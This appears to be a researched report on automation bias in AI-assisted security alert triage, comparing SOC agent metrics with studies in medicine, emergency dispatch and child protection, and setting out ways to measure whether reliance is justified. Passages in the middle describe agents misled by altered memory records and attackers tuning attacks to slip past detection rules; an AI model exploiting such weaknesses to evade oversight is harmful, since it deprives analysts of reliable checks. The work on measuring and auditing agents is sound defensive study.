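The models' labels were identical in both columns, and only the human answers used to mark them had changed. The number of excerpts labeled "basing decisions on data" rose from four to 19 when people saw GPT-4's suggestions. When the interface highlighted GPT-4's suggested labels in advance, the share that all five people chose rose from 8% to 38%, and such agreement would normally make a set of labels look more reliable.

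These workers weren't experts, and the right theme for a conversation is partly a matter of opinion. Some may have improved their answers by taking a suggestion. Whether an alert reflects a real break-in has a more definite answer, so analysts should be harder to sway.

The Microsoft trial suggests that security analysts are affected too. Based on Bono's table of decisions, analysts' answers matched the agent's verdicts on about 65% of emails in the control group and about 83% in the group that saw the verdicts. The agent was 92% accurate in both cases. Most of the 18-point increase came from analysts accepting correct benign verdicts, so seeing the verdict often helped them. But a manager tracking only the agreement rate would think the agent had improved.

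The human answers can also share the AI's mistakes from the start. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, asked 51 school students to look for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays, with and without an AI trained on labels from the same public collection. If the collection and the AI had both missed a case, students scored a point for agreeing with the AI and lost one for spotting the disease. The students' accuracy rose with the AI from 60.4% to 65.3% when judged by the collection's labels. It rose from 78.4% to 80.8% when judged by a new panel of radiologists, an increase that could be due to chance.

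The panel's result is only weak evidence that the original gain was inflated. The result covered 27 images, because the panel considered the other 23 too ambiguous to judge. The panel's members also often disagreed before they met to settle their differences.

Tsegai and colleagues avoided these problems in their test of triage agents. They took the true answers from records of the simulated attacks, hid them from the agents, and used them only for scoring. A working SOC has no such record of what its attackers did.

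### Elastic's rise from 60% to 92%

Elastic's "AI verdict correctness" rose from 60% to 92%. Elastic calculates it by comparing the agent's verdict with the reason an analyst selects when closing the case, so it measures how often analysts agree with the agent. The analysts could see the verdict when they chose the reason, and they could also agree by clicking the "Close Case: AI Correct" button.

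The two percentages probably measure different things. When the figure was 60%, analysts had stopped reading the AI summaries, so many of their decisions must have been close to independent. By the time it reached 92%, they were reading the summaries and often closing cases in one step. Some of the increase could therefore come from analysts following the agent more often, as in the Microsoft trial.

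The agents probably did improve. Elastic gave them the instructions that its engineers write for each detection rule, along with information such as whether an employee had just joined or was about to leave. Both should help an agent make fewer mistakes. But Elastic also gave them the closing reasons analysts chose in the previous 30 days of cases on the same rule, which would help an agent predict an analyst's choice even when the analyst is wrong.

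Elastic gives the example of a rule that has fired 50 times, with 48 false positives. An agent that had learned only to answer "false positive" would match the analysts on 48 of the 50 cases, or 96%, and miss the other two. The 92% figure doesn't separate missed threats from false alarms, so it can't show whether something similar happened across the SOC.

Elastic has since decided to let AI close 12% of cases by itself, based on its accuracy at each confidence level, according to the summary of a later post in *Articles by Maggie Musquez*. If "accuracy" again means agreement with analysts who had seen the verdict, their willingness to follow the agent helped justify removing them from those cases. Elastic will also have no analyst decisions to compare with the agent's verdicts in the cases it closes alone.

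### Stellar Cyber's 99.7%

Stellar Cyber, another security company, announced that its triage agent had evaluated 138,475 real alerts over 124 days of customer trials and reached the same verdict as human analysts 99.7% of the time. The company also said that the system closed 64% of those alerts (about 88,600) as false positives and escalated 15%.

Help Net Security's *Analysts got 19 minutes back every hour* gives the actual counts, which are much lower. The agent closed 8,047 alerts, described as 64% of its verdicts, and escalated 1,875. That implies a total of about 12,600 verdicts (8,047 / 0.64). The escalations fit that total, since they are 15% of it. The agent therefore seems to have issued a verdict on only about 9% of the alerts in the headline.

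| If the agreement rate covers | Disagreements implied by 99.7% |
|---|---|
| All 138,475 alerts | About 415 |
| About 12,600 verdicts | About 38 |

The larger number may include alerts that the system grouped together or examined without reaching a verdict, but neither account explains the difference. It is also unclear how many of the 8,047 closures a person judged. The company says the system handled false positives "before a human ever opens them". If nobody opened an alert, there was no human verdict to agree with, and counting a lack of objection as agreement would raise the score.

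If the 99.7% agreement rate covers all 12,600 verdicts, people disagreed with at most 38 of the 1,875 escalations, so they confirmed about 98% of them. An agent that called every alert benign couldn't have achieved this, so the large share of harmless alerts doesn't fully explain the result. The agent's escalations may well have been very good, but we can infer little from this about how many threats were among the alerts it closed. Stellar Cyber calls the study independent, although the findings come from reports that customers submitted at the end of their trials.

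The company's communications manager told Help Net Security that a human review step would remain for the foreseeable future because one missed call could grow into a disaster.

### Success on common alerts and failure on rare ones

An accurate overall score can still mislead an analyst about an unusual alert. Suppose the totals in the example stay the same, and 9,500 of the 10,000 alerts are of familiar kinds. The agent catches 95% of the threats among those and 70% of the threats among the other 500.

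| Kind of alert | Alerts | Threats | Threats missed | Benign verdicts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 9,500 | 40 | 2 | 1 in about 4,600 |
| Unusual | 500 | 60 | 18 | 1 in about 25 |
| All | 10,000 | 100 | 20 | 1 in about 486 |

An analyst who learns from the whole queue will expect a benign verdict to be wrong about once in 500. For unusual alerts, which contain nearly all the misses, the error rate is close to 20 times higher. The analyst mostly sees familiar alerts, where the agent is almost never wrong.

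The evidence that people carry trust over in this way is mixed. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people who received feedback carried their trust from one question to the next, even though the questions covered several subjects. But in *Bias in the Loop* (2025), where people corrected an AI's answers about tables of emissions data, the AI's accuracy on the first three screens made no difference to how they treated its suggestions on the next seven.

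Analysts who know an agent well may trust it more on some kinds of alert than on others. At the university SOC, analysts could avoid giving the Companion tickets they expected it to handle badly. But to know which tickets those are, analysts need to have seen the agent fail on them, which is less likely when the tickets are rare and the failures are misses.

Formal tests can have the same weakness. AIDA's low miss rate came from a sample that was mostly website scans, and the login alerts in it were mostly harmless. The rate is therefore very little evidence of how AIDA would handle a stolen password.

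### What changes after trust has formed

An agent's past accuracy is a guide to its next verdict only if the agent and its cases stay much the same. According to The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026), AI-related alerts rose by 685% between February and June 2026, and 5.8% of them were genuine security risks, nearly six times the base rate in the example. Even if the agent kept the same recall and false alarm rate on these alerts, about one in 81 of its benign verdicts would be wrong, instead of one in 486. An analyst used to the old queue would have no obvious reason to start checking more.

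The right answer can also change while the alert stays the same. *REFINE* (Chen, Long and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a malicious address that analysts used to escalate, but which needs no response once the firewall blocks it. Business priorities and the amount of risk a company will accept also shift, so instructions that matched the analysts' decisions last month may no longer match them.

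Chen and colleagues measured this kind of drift with alerts from a large company's SOC. Their system repeatedly rewrites an agent's triage instructions until the agent catches every threat in a set of 100 past alerts. They did this for four types of alert, then tested each set of instructions on 150 later alerts. Recall stayed at 100% for three types and fell to 80.7% for the fourth. On that fourth type, the two other self-improving methods they tested reached only 49–58%.

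One of the later test sets contained only five threats, and an agent with a true recall of 80% would catch all five about a third of the time. Perfect recall on so few threats is therefore weak evidence that the agent is still reliable. An alert also counts as a threat only if the company's analysts escalated it, so an attack that both the analysts and the agent dismissed would count as a success for the agent.

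A failing data source could do similar damage. If a log stops arriving, a search of it returns nothing, and the agents that Tsegai and colleagues tested often treated an empty search as a sign that an alert was harmless. An attacker who learned what an agent tends to clear could presumably also design attacks to match. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) cites researchers who built attacks to get past widely used detection rules and evaded nearly half of the rules on a company's live network.

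Analysts would struggle to notice any of these changes. If the example agent's recall fell from 80% to 40%, its benign verdicts would still be right 99.4% of the time, compared with 99.8% before.

### How an accepted mistake could become a precedent

Elastic's pattern-finding agent reads how analysts closed past cases from the same rule, and it is instructed that the closing reason an analyst picked "should be seen as the truth". Suppose the agent wrongly clears an attack and the analyst clicks to agree. The case file now records an analyst's judgement that the activity is benign. When the rule fires again, the agent finds that judgement and has more reason to clear the alert. The next analyst sees a benign verdict supported by a past case, and if they also agree, the agent will have two past cases that support clearing the next alert.

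This sequence is an inference from the design, and Elastic doesn't report that it has happened. The agent looks back only 30 days, so a mistake would drop out of its history if the rule didn't fire for that long. If the rule fired more often, each accepted error could renew the precedent for another 30 days.

The same mechanism can spread corrections. In Elastic's published example, past cases helped the agent recognise that it had been classifying a certain kind of activity too severely. Analysts routinely make this kind of correction because they investigate alerts the agent labels malicious. They have fewer chances to correct a wrong benign verdict, so learning from their closures could gradually make an agent more lenient.

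Experiments on other kinds of agent show that stored mistakes can affect later work. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) tested an agent that plans a car's route through traffic by consulting records of past drives. When the researchers added errors to the initial records, the agent's performance dropped rapidly within 500 runs. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) describes how an agent can infer a faulty rule from experience, act on it, and then save a summary of those actions to memory.

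A false record can also look like good evidence. In *MemDoctor* (2026), researchers altered facts in an agent's memory and then asked it questions. The alterations raised its failure rate by 43 percentage points, and it cited the altered record in 97% of its wrong answers. When asked to diagnose these failures without being told that the answer was wrong, the model found no problem in two-thirds of cases. The test covered only 20 scenes and did not involve security, but an analyst reading "matches an earlier benign case" would have much the same difficulty detecting a false record.

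SOCs already turn past decisions to close alerts into lasting policy without AI. When a detection rule raises too many false alarms, engineers often add an exclusion so that the rule no longer fires on certain activity. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran examined nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a large public collection of detection rules. Contributors added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times, and an estimated 86.7% of exclusions were still in force after three years.

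One rule, for example, raised an alert whenever someone deleted or disabled important scheduled tasks in Windows. Upgrades to Microsoft's antivirus program kept triggering it, so a contributor changed the rule to ignore actions by machine accounts. The decision was sensible, but the rule has no note on when to reconsider it. Exclusions lasted about as long in rules that were the collection's only way to detect a particular attack technique as they did in other rules. The person dealing with unwanted alerts has a reason to add an exclusion, but nobody is responsible for removing it later.

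### When analysts trust a useful agent too little

Analysts can also trust the same agent too little. Those who work only on the 278 flagged alerts in the example will find that 198 of them, or 71%, are false alarms. They may decide that the agent is useless, although more than one in four flagged alerts is a threat, compared with one in 100 across the whole queue.

Elastic's analysts had better reason to ignore their agent when its verdicts matched their decisions only 60% of the time. Reading a wrong summary took them longer than investigating the case themselves, and in a queue of mostly harmless alerts, always guessing "benign" would probably have scored higher. But analysts who stop reading an agent's verdicts can't notice when it gets better. Elastic kept automatically comparing the verdicts with closing reasons whether or not anyone read the summaries, so the team could see that something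 had changed.

Other evidence suggests that many analysts remain cautious. Chen and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Singh and colleagues in which analysts used language models mainly to understand material and seldom to decide what to do with an alert. In *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC*, Kelly (2026) reports a Dropzone AI survey in which 39% of respondents had AI in full production, but describes trust as still lacking.

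In *Bias in the Loop*, the people who liked AI least were more accurate overall because they left fewer of its errors uncorrected, but they had to review every item. Most SOCs can't do that. In the Dropzone survey, only 2% of organisations said they fully investigate every alert, and respondents reported that 55% of alerts are never investigated. Dropzone benefits from a high figure because it sells agents that investigate alerts, but Microsoft's estimate is similar, at nearly half.

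At that rate, a SOC without an agent would investigate 4,500 of the 10,000 alerts in the example. If it chose them at random, they would include 45 threats. If its analysts recognised 82% of those, as unaided analysts did in Microsoft's trial, they would catch 37. With the agent, analysts would need to read only the 278 flagged alerts, which include 80 threats. If they confirmed 88% of those, as in the trial, they would catch 70.

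This exaggerates the agent's advantage, because SOCs don't choose alerts at random. They usually start with the most severe, which should include more of the threats. But to catch 70 threats without the agent, as many as with it, the SOC would have to rank alerts well enough to investigate about 86 of the 100 threats. If its ranking is worse than that, it would miss more attacks without the agent than by trusting all of the agent's benign verdicts, even though the agent misses one threat in five.

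## Do the same patterns appear in medicine and child protection?

Doctors follow wrong AI advice much as security analysts do, and less experienced doctors tend to follow it most. Emergency dispatchers in Copenhagen, by contrast, made little use of an alert that detected more cardiac arrests than they did. Child protection staff in one American county were less likely to follow a tool's risk scores when a software fault had distorted the scores.

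### Wrong suggestions about mammograms

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) report the largest drop in accuracy, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for describing breast findings. The radiologists believed an AI product was suggesting the ratings, but *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) notes that the researchers simulated the product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

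| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists averaged more than 15 years in the job, but they still gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggested rating was wrong, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

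These figures don't show how much harm the wrong suggestions did, because the radiologists never rated mammograms without a suggestion. If the inexperienced group would have been right 60% of the time alone, for example, wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by 40 percentage points and right ones raised it by 20. A wrong rating also doesn't always mean a missed cancer, since BI-RADS guides the next step in care but isn't a diagnosis.

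Other research does suggest harm. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites a study in which wrong computer prompts made readers miss cancers they had recognised unaided. It also describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but some of it was labelled as coming from an AI. Wrong advice lowered accuracy whatever the label, so people may defer to advice in general, not only to machines.

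### Wrong advice compared with no advice

In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) measured how clinicians performed without AI as well as with it. They gave 259 clinicians in nine US states written cases of hospital patients who were struggling to breathe. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or any combination of these, and the clinicians chose which conditions to treat. They worked alone on three cases and then had an AI's help on six more. The AI gave a score from 0 to 100 for each condition, without reasons.

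The table covers conditions on which the AI's score was likely to mislead. About 89% of those scores were wrong.

| | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians alone | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| With the AI's score | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| With the score withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Misleading scores made both kinds of error more common, whereas in the Microsoft trial only wrong benign verdicts had a clear effect on analysts. The unaided cases always came first, so tiredness may explain part of the drop in accuracy.

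The last row shows what happened when the AI withheld its score and displayed the message "the model defers to you". Clinicians no longer gave extra unneeded treatments, but they missed as many needed ones as when they saw a misleading score. They had confirmed beforehand that the AI could withhold a score whether or not it predicted that the patient had the condition. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may still have read the missing score as a sign that the condition was absent, or thought more about the conditions with scores.

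When an agent answered "uncertain", analysts at the university SOC often had local knowledge that justified closing the ticket as benign. An analyst without that knowledge could make the same mistake as the clinicians and treat the missing verdict as reassurance.

Showing what a score is based on may not solve the problem. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice lowered clinicians' accuracy even when it came with visual explanations.

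### Written advice from language models

Training in how to use AI doesn't fully protect doctors from wrong advice. In *Trust or Verify?*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) designed a trial of doctors using ChatGPT (GPT-4o). NEJM Clinician reports that 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six fictitious cases. The researchers randomly assigned them to receive either error-free recommendations or ones with serious mistakes inserted. The doctors who received flawed recommendations scored significantly lower.

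About 70% of participants chose to consult ChatGPT. The rest never saw the mistakes, so the average probably understates the effect on those who consulted it.

A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), tested whether a warning would help. It gave 72 doctors trained in AI six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations for three of the cases contained deliberate errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating and a traffic light based on the average from three language models.

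The group with the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning, though the true gain could be anywhere from about 1 to 14 points. Overall scores can't show whether these doctors rejected more of the wrong recommendations or accepted more of the right ones.

### Doctors who answered first

In the next two studies, doctors recorded their own answer before seeing the AI's, so the researchers could see when the AI led a doctor to change a right answer to a wrong one. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After answering, they saw an AI's choice and passages from guidelines and textbooks. They rated whether each passage supported that choice, and could then change their own answer.

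The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. In 48 cases, the AI was wrong and the doctor had been right. The doctors' response in these cases depended on how they had rated the passages.

| Doctor's view of the passages | Times the AI was wrong and the doctor had been right | Doctor kept the right answer |
|---|---|---|
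| None supported the AI | 25 | 23 (92%) |
| At least one supported the AI | 23 | 8 (35%) |

Doctors had to rate every passage, so failing to open the evidence doesn't fully explain these errors. Chanda and colleagues suggest that a passage about the right disease or drug can seem to support an answer without establishing it. An analyst could make the same mistake with a genuine screenshot that has little to do with the verdict.

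But the researchers didn't vary the quality of the passages, and doctors rated them after seeing the AI's choice. Doctors who already doubted their own answers may have been more willing both to see support in a passage and to switch. The numbers are also small.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the experts repeated the task with an AI's estimate on the screen. The display also marked the cells the AI had detected and showed example images to explain the AI's reasoning. An estimate counted as correct if it correctly placed the image above or below 25%, a threshold that matters for DNA testing.

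In 38 of the 560 assisted estimates (7%), an expert who had been right followed the AI to the wrong side of the threshold. In another 29, the AI helped an expert correct a mistake. The experts' estimates still improved on average. Without time pressure, their typical error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7.

The 7% figure is a share of all assisted estimates, including those where the AI was right or the expert had already been wrong. So the share of misleading advice that experts followed must have been higher.

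Rosbach and colleagues also measured anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a number one has just seen. For example, an expert who first estimates 20%, sees the AI's estimate of 40% and settles on 30% has moved halfway. In a statistical model of the final estimates, the AI's estimate had a weight of 0.44 and the expert's earlier estimate a weight of 0.55. But nobody repeated the task without the AI, so some of the movement may be ordinary variation between estimates made two weeks apart.

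Answering before seeing the AI's advice may have protected people when that advice was wrong. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which clinicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own view. This could help explain why wrong advice seems to have affected the pathologists less than the radiologists, although the tasks and measures were too different for a direct comparison.

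### Experience and time pressure

Less experienced people relied more on the AI in most of these studies. In the pathology experiment, reliance was measured from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (copying it), and it fell by 0.06 with each step up through four bands of experience. Among the clinicians treating breathing problems, misleading scores reduced accuracy by 18 percentage points for nurse practitioners and physician assistants and by 10 for doctors, who have longer training. Jabbour and colleagues didn't test whether that difference was statistically significant.

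Inexperienced doctors may also benefit most from good advice. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025), language models' suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced doctors but not those of specialists. Biased suggestions removed much of that benefit. A SOC that keeps junior analysts from using its agent would therefore avoid some errors but could lose much of the agent's value.

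Only the pathology study tested time pressure directly. The experts made half of their estimates with a 10-second countdown. The countdown didn't make them more likely to follow the AI across the threshold, which happened in 19 of 280 estimates in each condition. But when they did, their estimates were further from the truth, by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. Their overall reliance on the AI also rose with the countdown, from 0.48 to 0.54. An analyst's time pressure comes from a long queue rather than a countdown, so the effect in a SOC could differ.

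### An alert that dispatchers made little use of

*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) studied real emergency calls in Copenhagen. Software analyzed each call and estimated, second by second, whether the patient's heart had stopped. When it flagged a possible cardiac arrest, the researchers randomly chose whether the dispatcher would see an alert. Dispatchers who accepted an alert were supposed to send an ambulance and a doctor immediately.

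Over all calls, the software detected 85.0% of cardiac arrests and the dispatchers 77.5%. The trial's main comparison covered 654 confirmed arrests that the software had detected. Dispatchers recognised 93.1% of them with the alert and 90.5% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Recognition took about 1.7 minutes with or without the alert. If dispatchers had followed every alert they saw, they would have recognised the 22 arrests they missed despite an alert, and acted about 20 seconds sooner.

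Dispatchers already recognised nine in 10 of these arrests, so even perfect use of the alert would have added only 9.5 percentage points. The result is compatible with anything from a loss of about two points to a gain of about seven, so the trial doesn't rule out a useful effect. The Microsoft trial had a similar result for malicious verdicts, because analysts recognised most of the flagged threats without help.

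Dispatchers also had a reason to doubt the alerts. About 0.7% of calls involved a cardiac arrest, and only 17.8% of alerts were correct. The software gave no explanations that might have helped dispatchers identify the correct ones, as *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* notes.

Following every alert might still have been worthwhile. Across both groups, it would have led dispatchers to recognise 54 more arrests and send 1,519 more ambulances at full emergency response, or about 28 for each additional arrest. That would have increased emergency ambulance dispatches by only 2.7%. A SOC faces the same choice when most of the alerts an agent labels malicious are false alarms but the few real threats could do great damage.

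Doctors don't always benefit from a capable language model either. *AI Consilium* describes a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues in which access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, even though GPT-4 performed strongly by itself. In a later trial, doctors who used GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks but took longer.

### Wrong risk scores in child protection

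The best evidence of people resisting a tool's mistakes comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff on its child welfare hotline decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016, the county gave them a tool that used government records to produce a risk score from 1 to 20. If the tool predicted a high enough risk that a child would be removed from home, it labelled the case a "mandatory" investigation. Staff could still decline to investigate with a supervisor's approval.

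A fault then made the tool read some information in the records as zero, so staff saw wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with those shown to staff and with the decisions staff had made.

Staff took the tool into account. After its introduction, they investigated more of the highest-risk cases and fewer of the lower-risk ones, while the overall share of cases investigated stayed at about 45%. But they investigated only 66% of the cases labelled mandatory, and 57% of those labelled mandatory by mistake.

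Staff were better at recognising when a score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the rest. Their extra concern was often justified, as social workers offered services to more than half of the investigated families whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others.

A low risk score is similar to a benign verdict, so this is the kind of mistake that security analysts in the Microsoft trial often accepted. But a benign verdict suggests closing the case, which Allegheny's tool never recommended. When the score was low, staff made the decision themselves.

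The evidence is limited because De-Arteaga and colleagues couldn't assign the faulty scores at random, and most were close to the correct ones. A "correct" score is the one the model would have calculated without the fault, and it could still be wrong about a child. Some scores also changed because information about the family changed after the call, although the researchers think this mattered less than the fault.

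### What helped staff notice

De-Arteaga and colleagues think one key factor was that staff had the information from the call and could still see the original records. The fault affected the tool's copy of a family's history but not those records, so if the tool counted no earlier cases for a parent who had several, staff could still see them.

Staff also had time to look through these records and had learned to make decisions before the tool existed. The researchers ask whether people hired later would do as well, since they might never learn to read the raw data. The same question applies to a SOC where new analysts see only cases an agent has already investigated.

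Discretion allowed staff to act on what they noticed. They declined to investigate a third of the mandatory cases, even though this required a supervisor's approval. But discretion doesn't guarantee better decisions, since Copenhagen's dispatchers used theirs to disregard correct alerts.

The tool gave only a score, which may have helped. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that a list of the facts behind each score might have exposed the fault, but might also have persuaded staff that they didn't need to check the records. Their study can't show which would have happened, or how much each of the other conditions contributed.

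### Why people caught some errors and not others

The format of the advice doesn't explain the difference between these studies.

| Setting | What the tool provided | What people could check it against | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | Suggested rating and a heatmap on the image | The same image | Usually wrong when the suggestion was wrong |
| Breathing problems | Bare scores | The same patient's file | Accuracy fell from 62% to 50% |
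| ChatGPT trials | Written recommendations | The same written case | Flawed advice lowered scores |
| Dermatology | An answer with source passages | The question and their own first answer | Gave up a right answer in 35% of conflicts |
| Pathology | An estimate, marked cells and example images | The same image | Wrong advice reversed a right judgement in 7% of estimates |
| Cardiac arrest calls | A bare alert | The live call | Recognition hardly changed |
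| Child protection | A bare score | The call and the original records | Less likely to follow wrong scores |

Scores shown on their own misled clinicians but mostly did not mislead the staff in Allegheny County. The mammography and pathology studies both used marked images, yet wrong advice seems to have had very different effects in the two. Only the ChatGPT trials used written advice, so none of these studies shows whether a written argument is more misleading than a score.

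The kind of error people had to find is a better explanation. In Allegheny County, the tool's data was wrong and staff could see the correct information. In most of the medical experiments, doctors had the same facts the AI used and had to trust their own interpretation over the AI's. The stakes may also have mattered, since the hotline staff were deciding about real children, while most of the doctors were answering test cases.

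Triage agents make both kinds of error. When the Companion searched only one log, an analyst could find the error by checking the search, much as hotline staff could find a missing family history. When an agent finds the right records but misinterprets them, the analyst, like the radiologist, has no second source that settles the question.

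## How can a team measure whether its reliance is justified?

To judge its reliance on an agent, a team has to determine the right answer for some cases without using the agent's verdict. Four ways of doing this are practical in a SOC.

| Method | What it shows | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and analyst judge the same cases separately | How often they disagree when neither influences the other | Analysts investigate every case in full, so the agent saves no time during the trial |
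| A second analyst re-reads a random sample of closed alerts without seeing the verdict | How many closed alerts were real threats | Thousands of checks if misses are rare |
| Staff place seeded cases in the queue | What share of planted threats the agent and analysts catch | Staff time to build convincing cases |
| Investigators trace incidents back to earlier closures | Which closures let a real attack continue | Little extra work, but a long delay and no count of undiscovered attacks |

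### Judging the same cases separately

In a separate-judgement trial, also called shadow mode or a silent trial, the agent investigates live alerts but analysts can't see its verdicts. The analysts work the same alerts as usual, and the team compares the answers afterwards.

A silent trial, in which the model's predictions are hidden from clinicians, can expose a failure before it does any harm. *The silent trial* describes a model for predicting blocked kidneys in infants. In development its AUC was 0.90, meaning it ranked a random positive case above a random negative one 90% of the time. In a silent trial on new patients, its AUC fell to 0.50, no better than chance. The patients' ages, the side of the blocked kidney and the image format had all shifted from the development data. After the researchers corrected for this, the model scored 0.85–0.91 on two more silent datasets.

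Swimlane's *How AI Can Deliver Clear and Defensible SOC Verdicts* recommends the same approach for triage. Swimlane, which sells security automation software, says it compared its agents with about 35,000 human investigations before trusting them to act alone. It suggests automatic closure for case types where the agent matches analysts at least 98% of the time, and one-click confirmation where it matches them 90% of the time.

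The 98% threshold is unsafe if threats are rare, because an agent that calls everything benign could qualify for automatic closure. A team should therefore separately count the alerts that the analyst judged malicious but the agent judged benign.

A separate-judgement trial can also estimate recall. Suppose there are 100 threats, and analysts working alone find 82 of them. If the agent flagged 66 of those 82, its estimated recall is about 80%, and the team can calculate this without knowing about the other 18. The estimate is too high if the threats that analysts miss are also harder for the agent. The trial also has to be long. At a base rate of 1%, it would need about 10,000 alerts to include 100 threats. At 0.01%, even 35,000 investigations would include only three or four threats.

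### Re-reading closed alerts

Once analysts can see the agent's verdicts, the team can draw a random sample of closed alerts and ask a second analyst to investigate each one from the logs, without seeing the agent's report or the first analyst's decision.

In English breast screening, two readers examine each woman's mammograms. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* used data on 1.12 million women to compare centres where the second reader could see the first reader's decision with centres where they couldn't. When the first reader wanted to recall a woman for more tests, the second was more likely to agree if they could see that decision. At centres that hid it, 22.1% of recalled women had cancer, compared with 20.6% at the other centres, and the number of cancers found did not clearly differ. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* found that in Scotland,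 where second readers could choose to look at the first decision, they agreed more often with colleagues more experienced than themselves. A reviewer who considers the agent an expert might defer to it in the same way.

Bortoluzzi (2026), in *AI Analyses in the SOC*, describes weekly random checks at InfoGuard, a security company. Software picks cases from groups based on sensor type and criticality, and reviewers work through a checklist. Overlooked incidents belong to the most serious class of error, and incomprehensible justifications belong to the next. Reviewers have to read the agent's report to judge its justification, so the check is blind only if they record their own verdict first. Bortoluzzi doesn't say whether InfoGuard's reviewers do this.

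### How many clean checks are enough?

If a share *p* of closures is wrong, the chance that *n* random checks find no errors is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance is 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So if *n* checks find no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3/*n*.

The last column below applies this to the agent from the earlier example queue, which missed one threat in five and was wrong on one benign verdict in 486.

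| Checks, all clean | 95% upper limit on the error rate | Chance of a clean result if 1 closure in 486 hides a threat |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | About 1 in 7 | 96% |
| 100 | 1 in 33 | 81% |
| 500 | 1 in 167 | 36% |
| 1,500 | 1 in 500 | 5% |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.2% |

SOCs usually check far fewer. *How to measure SOC quality* (Peters and Hencinski, 2021) describes how the security company Expel reviewed 20 of roughly 500 alerts a day and allowed up to four defects. The method comes from ISO 2859-1, a standard for inspecting goods in batches. It suits common faults such as skipped steps, and Expel used the results to make its investigations more consistent. But at 20 reviews a day, Expel would need 150 days without an error to reach 3,000 clean checks. *Quality Assurance in Intezer's Autonomous SOC* (Tevet, 2025) reports that analysts at Intezer, another security company, re-check a random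 5% of alerts. In the example queue, a random 5% of the benign verdicts would contain one miss on average, and more than a third of the time it would contain none.

Even a limit of "fewer than 1 in 1,000" may not be demanding. If only one alert in 10,000 is an attack, an agent that closes every alert will meet it. A team should convert the limit into recall, which also requires checking the alerts the agent flagged. If an agent catches 80 threats and misses 20, but analysts also mistake 40 of its false alarms for threats, its recall will appear to be 86% (120 of 140) instead of 80%.

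Lawyers have had a similar problem when using software to find relevant documents. An article from ACEDS, a professional body for electronic discovery, describes a 2024 comparison by Grossman and colleagues. Estimates of recall, the share of relevant documents that were found, were 16 to 36 percentage points higher when based only on a sample of the discarded documents than when based on samples from every category. In one case, the estimate was 91% using only the discarded documents and 55% using every category.

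Reviewers make mistakes too. If they recognise 83% of misses, as unaided analysts did in Microsoft's trial, the team needs about 3,600 clean checks to support the same claim. Those analysts also wrongly flagged 35% of the harmless emails the agent had cleared. At that rate, 3,000 checks would produce about 1,050 false alarms for someone else to settle.

These checks could easily take as much time as the agent saves, an effect Bortoluzzi calls a "trust tax". Reading 3,000 emails at the pace of Microsoft's trial would take about 90 hours. Investigating 3,000 login alerts by hand, at the 78 minutes each took in the Cloud Security Alliance's study, would take 3,900 hours, or about two years for one analyst. A small SOC may have to accept a weaker claim about its agent, or focus its checks where misses are most likely.

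### Sampling by type, and again after changes

In the earlier example, unusual alerts made up 5% of the queue but contained 18 of the 20 missed threats. A random sample of 100 benign closures would include about five unusual alerts and have a 19% chance of containing a missed threat. If the team drew all 100 from the unusual alerts, the chance would be about 98%.

InfoGuard samples critical cases more often than others for this reason. To get an overall error rate from such a sample, a team has to weight each group's rate by that group's share of all closures. Otherwise the heavily sampled groups will distort the result.

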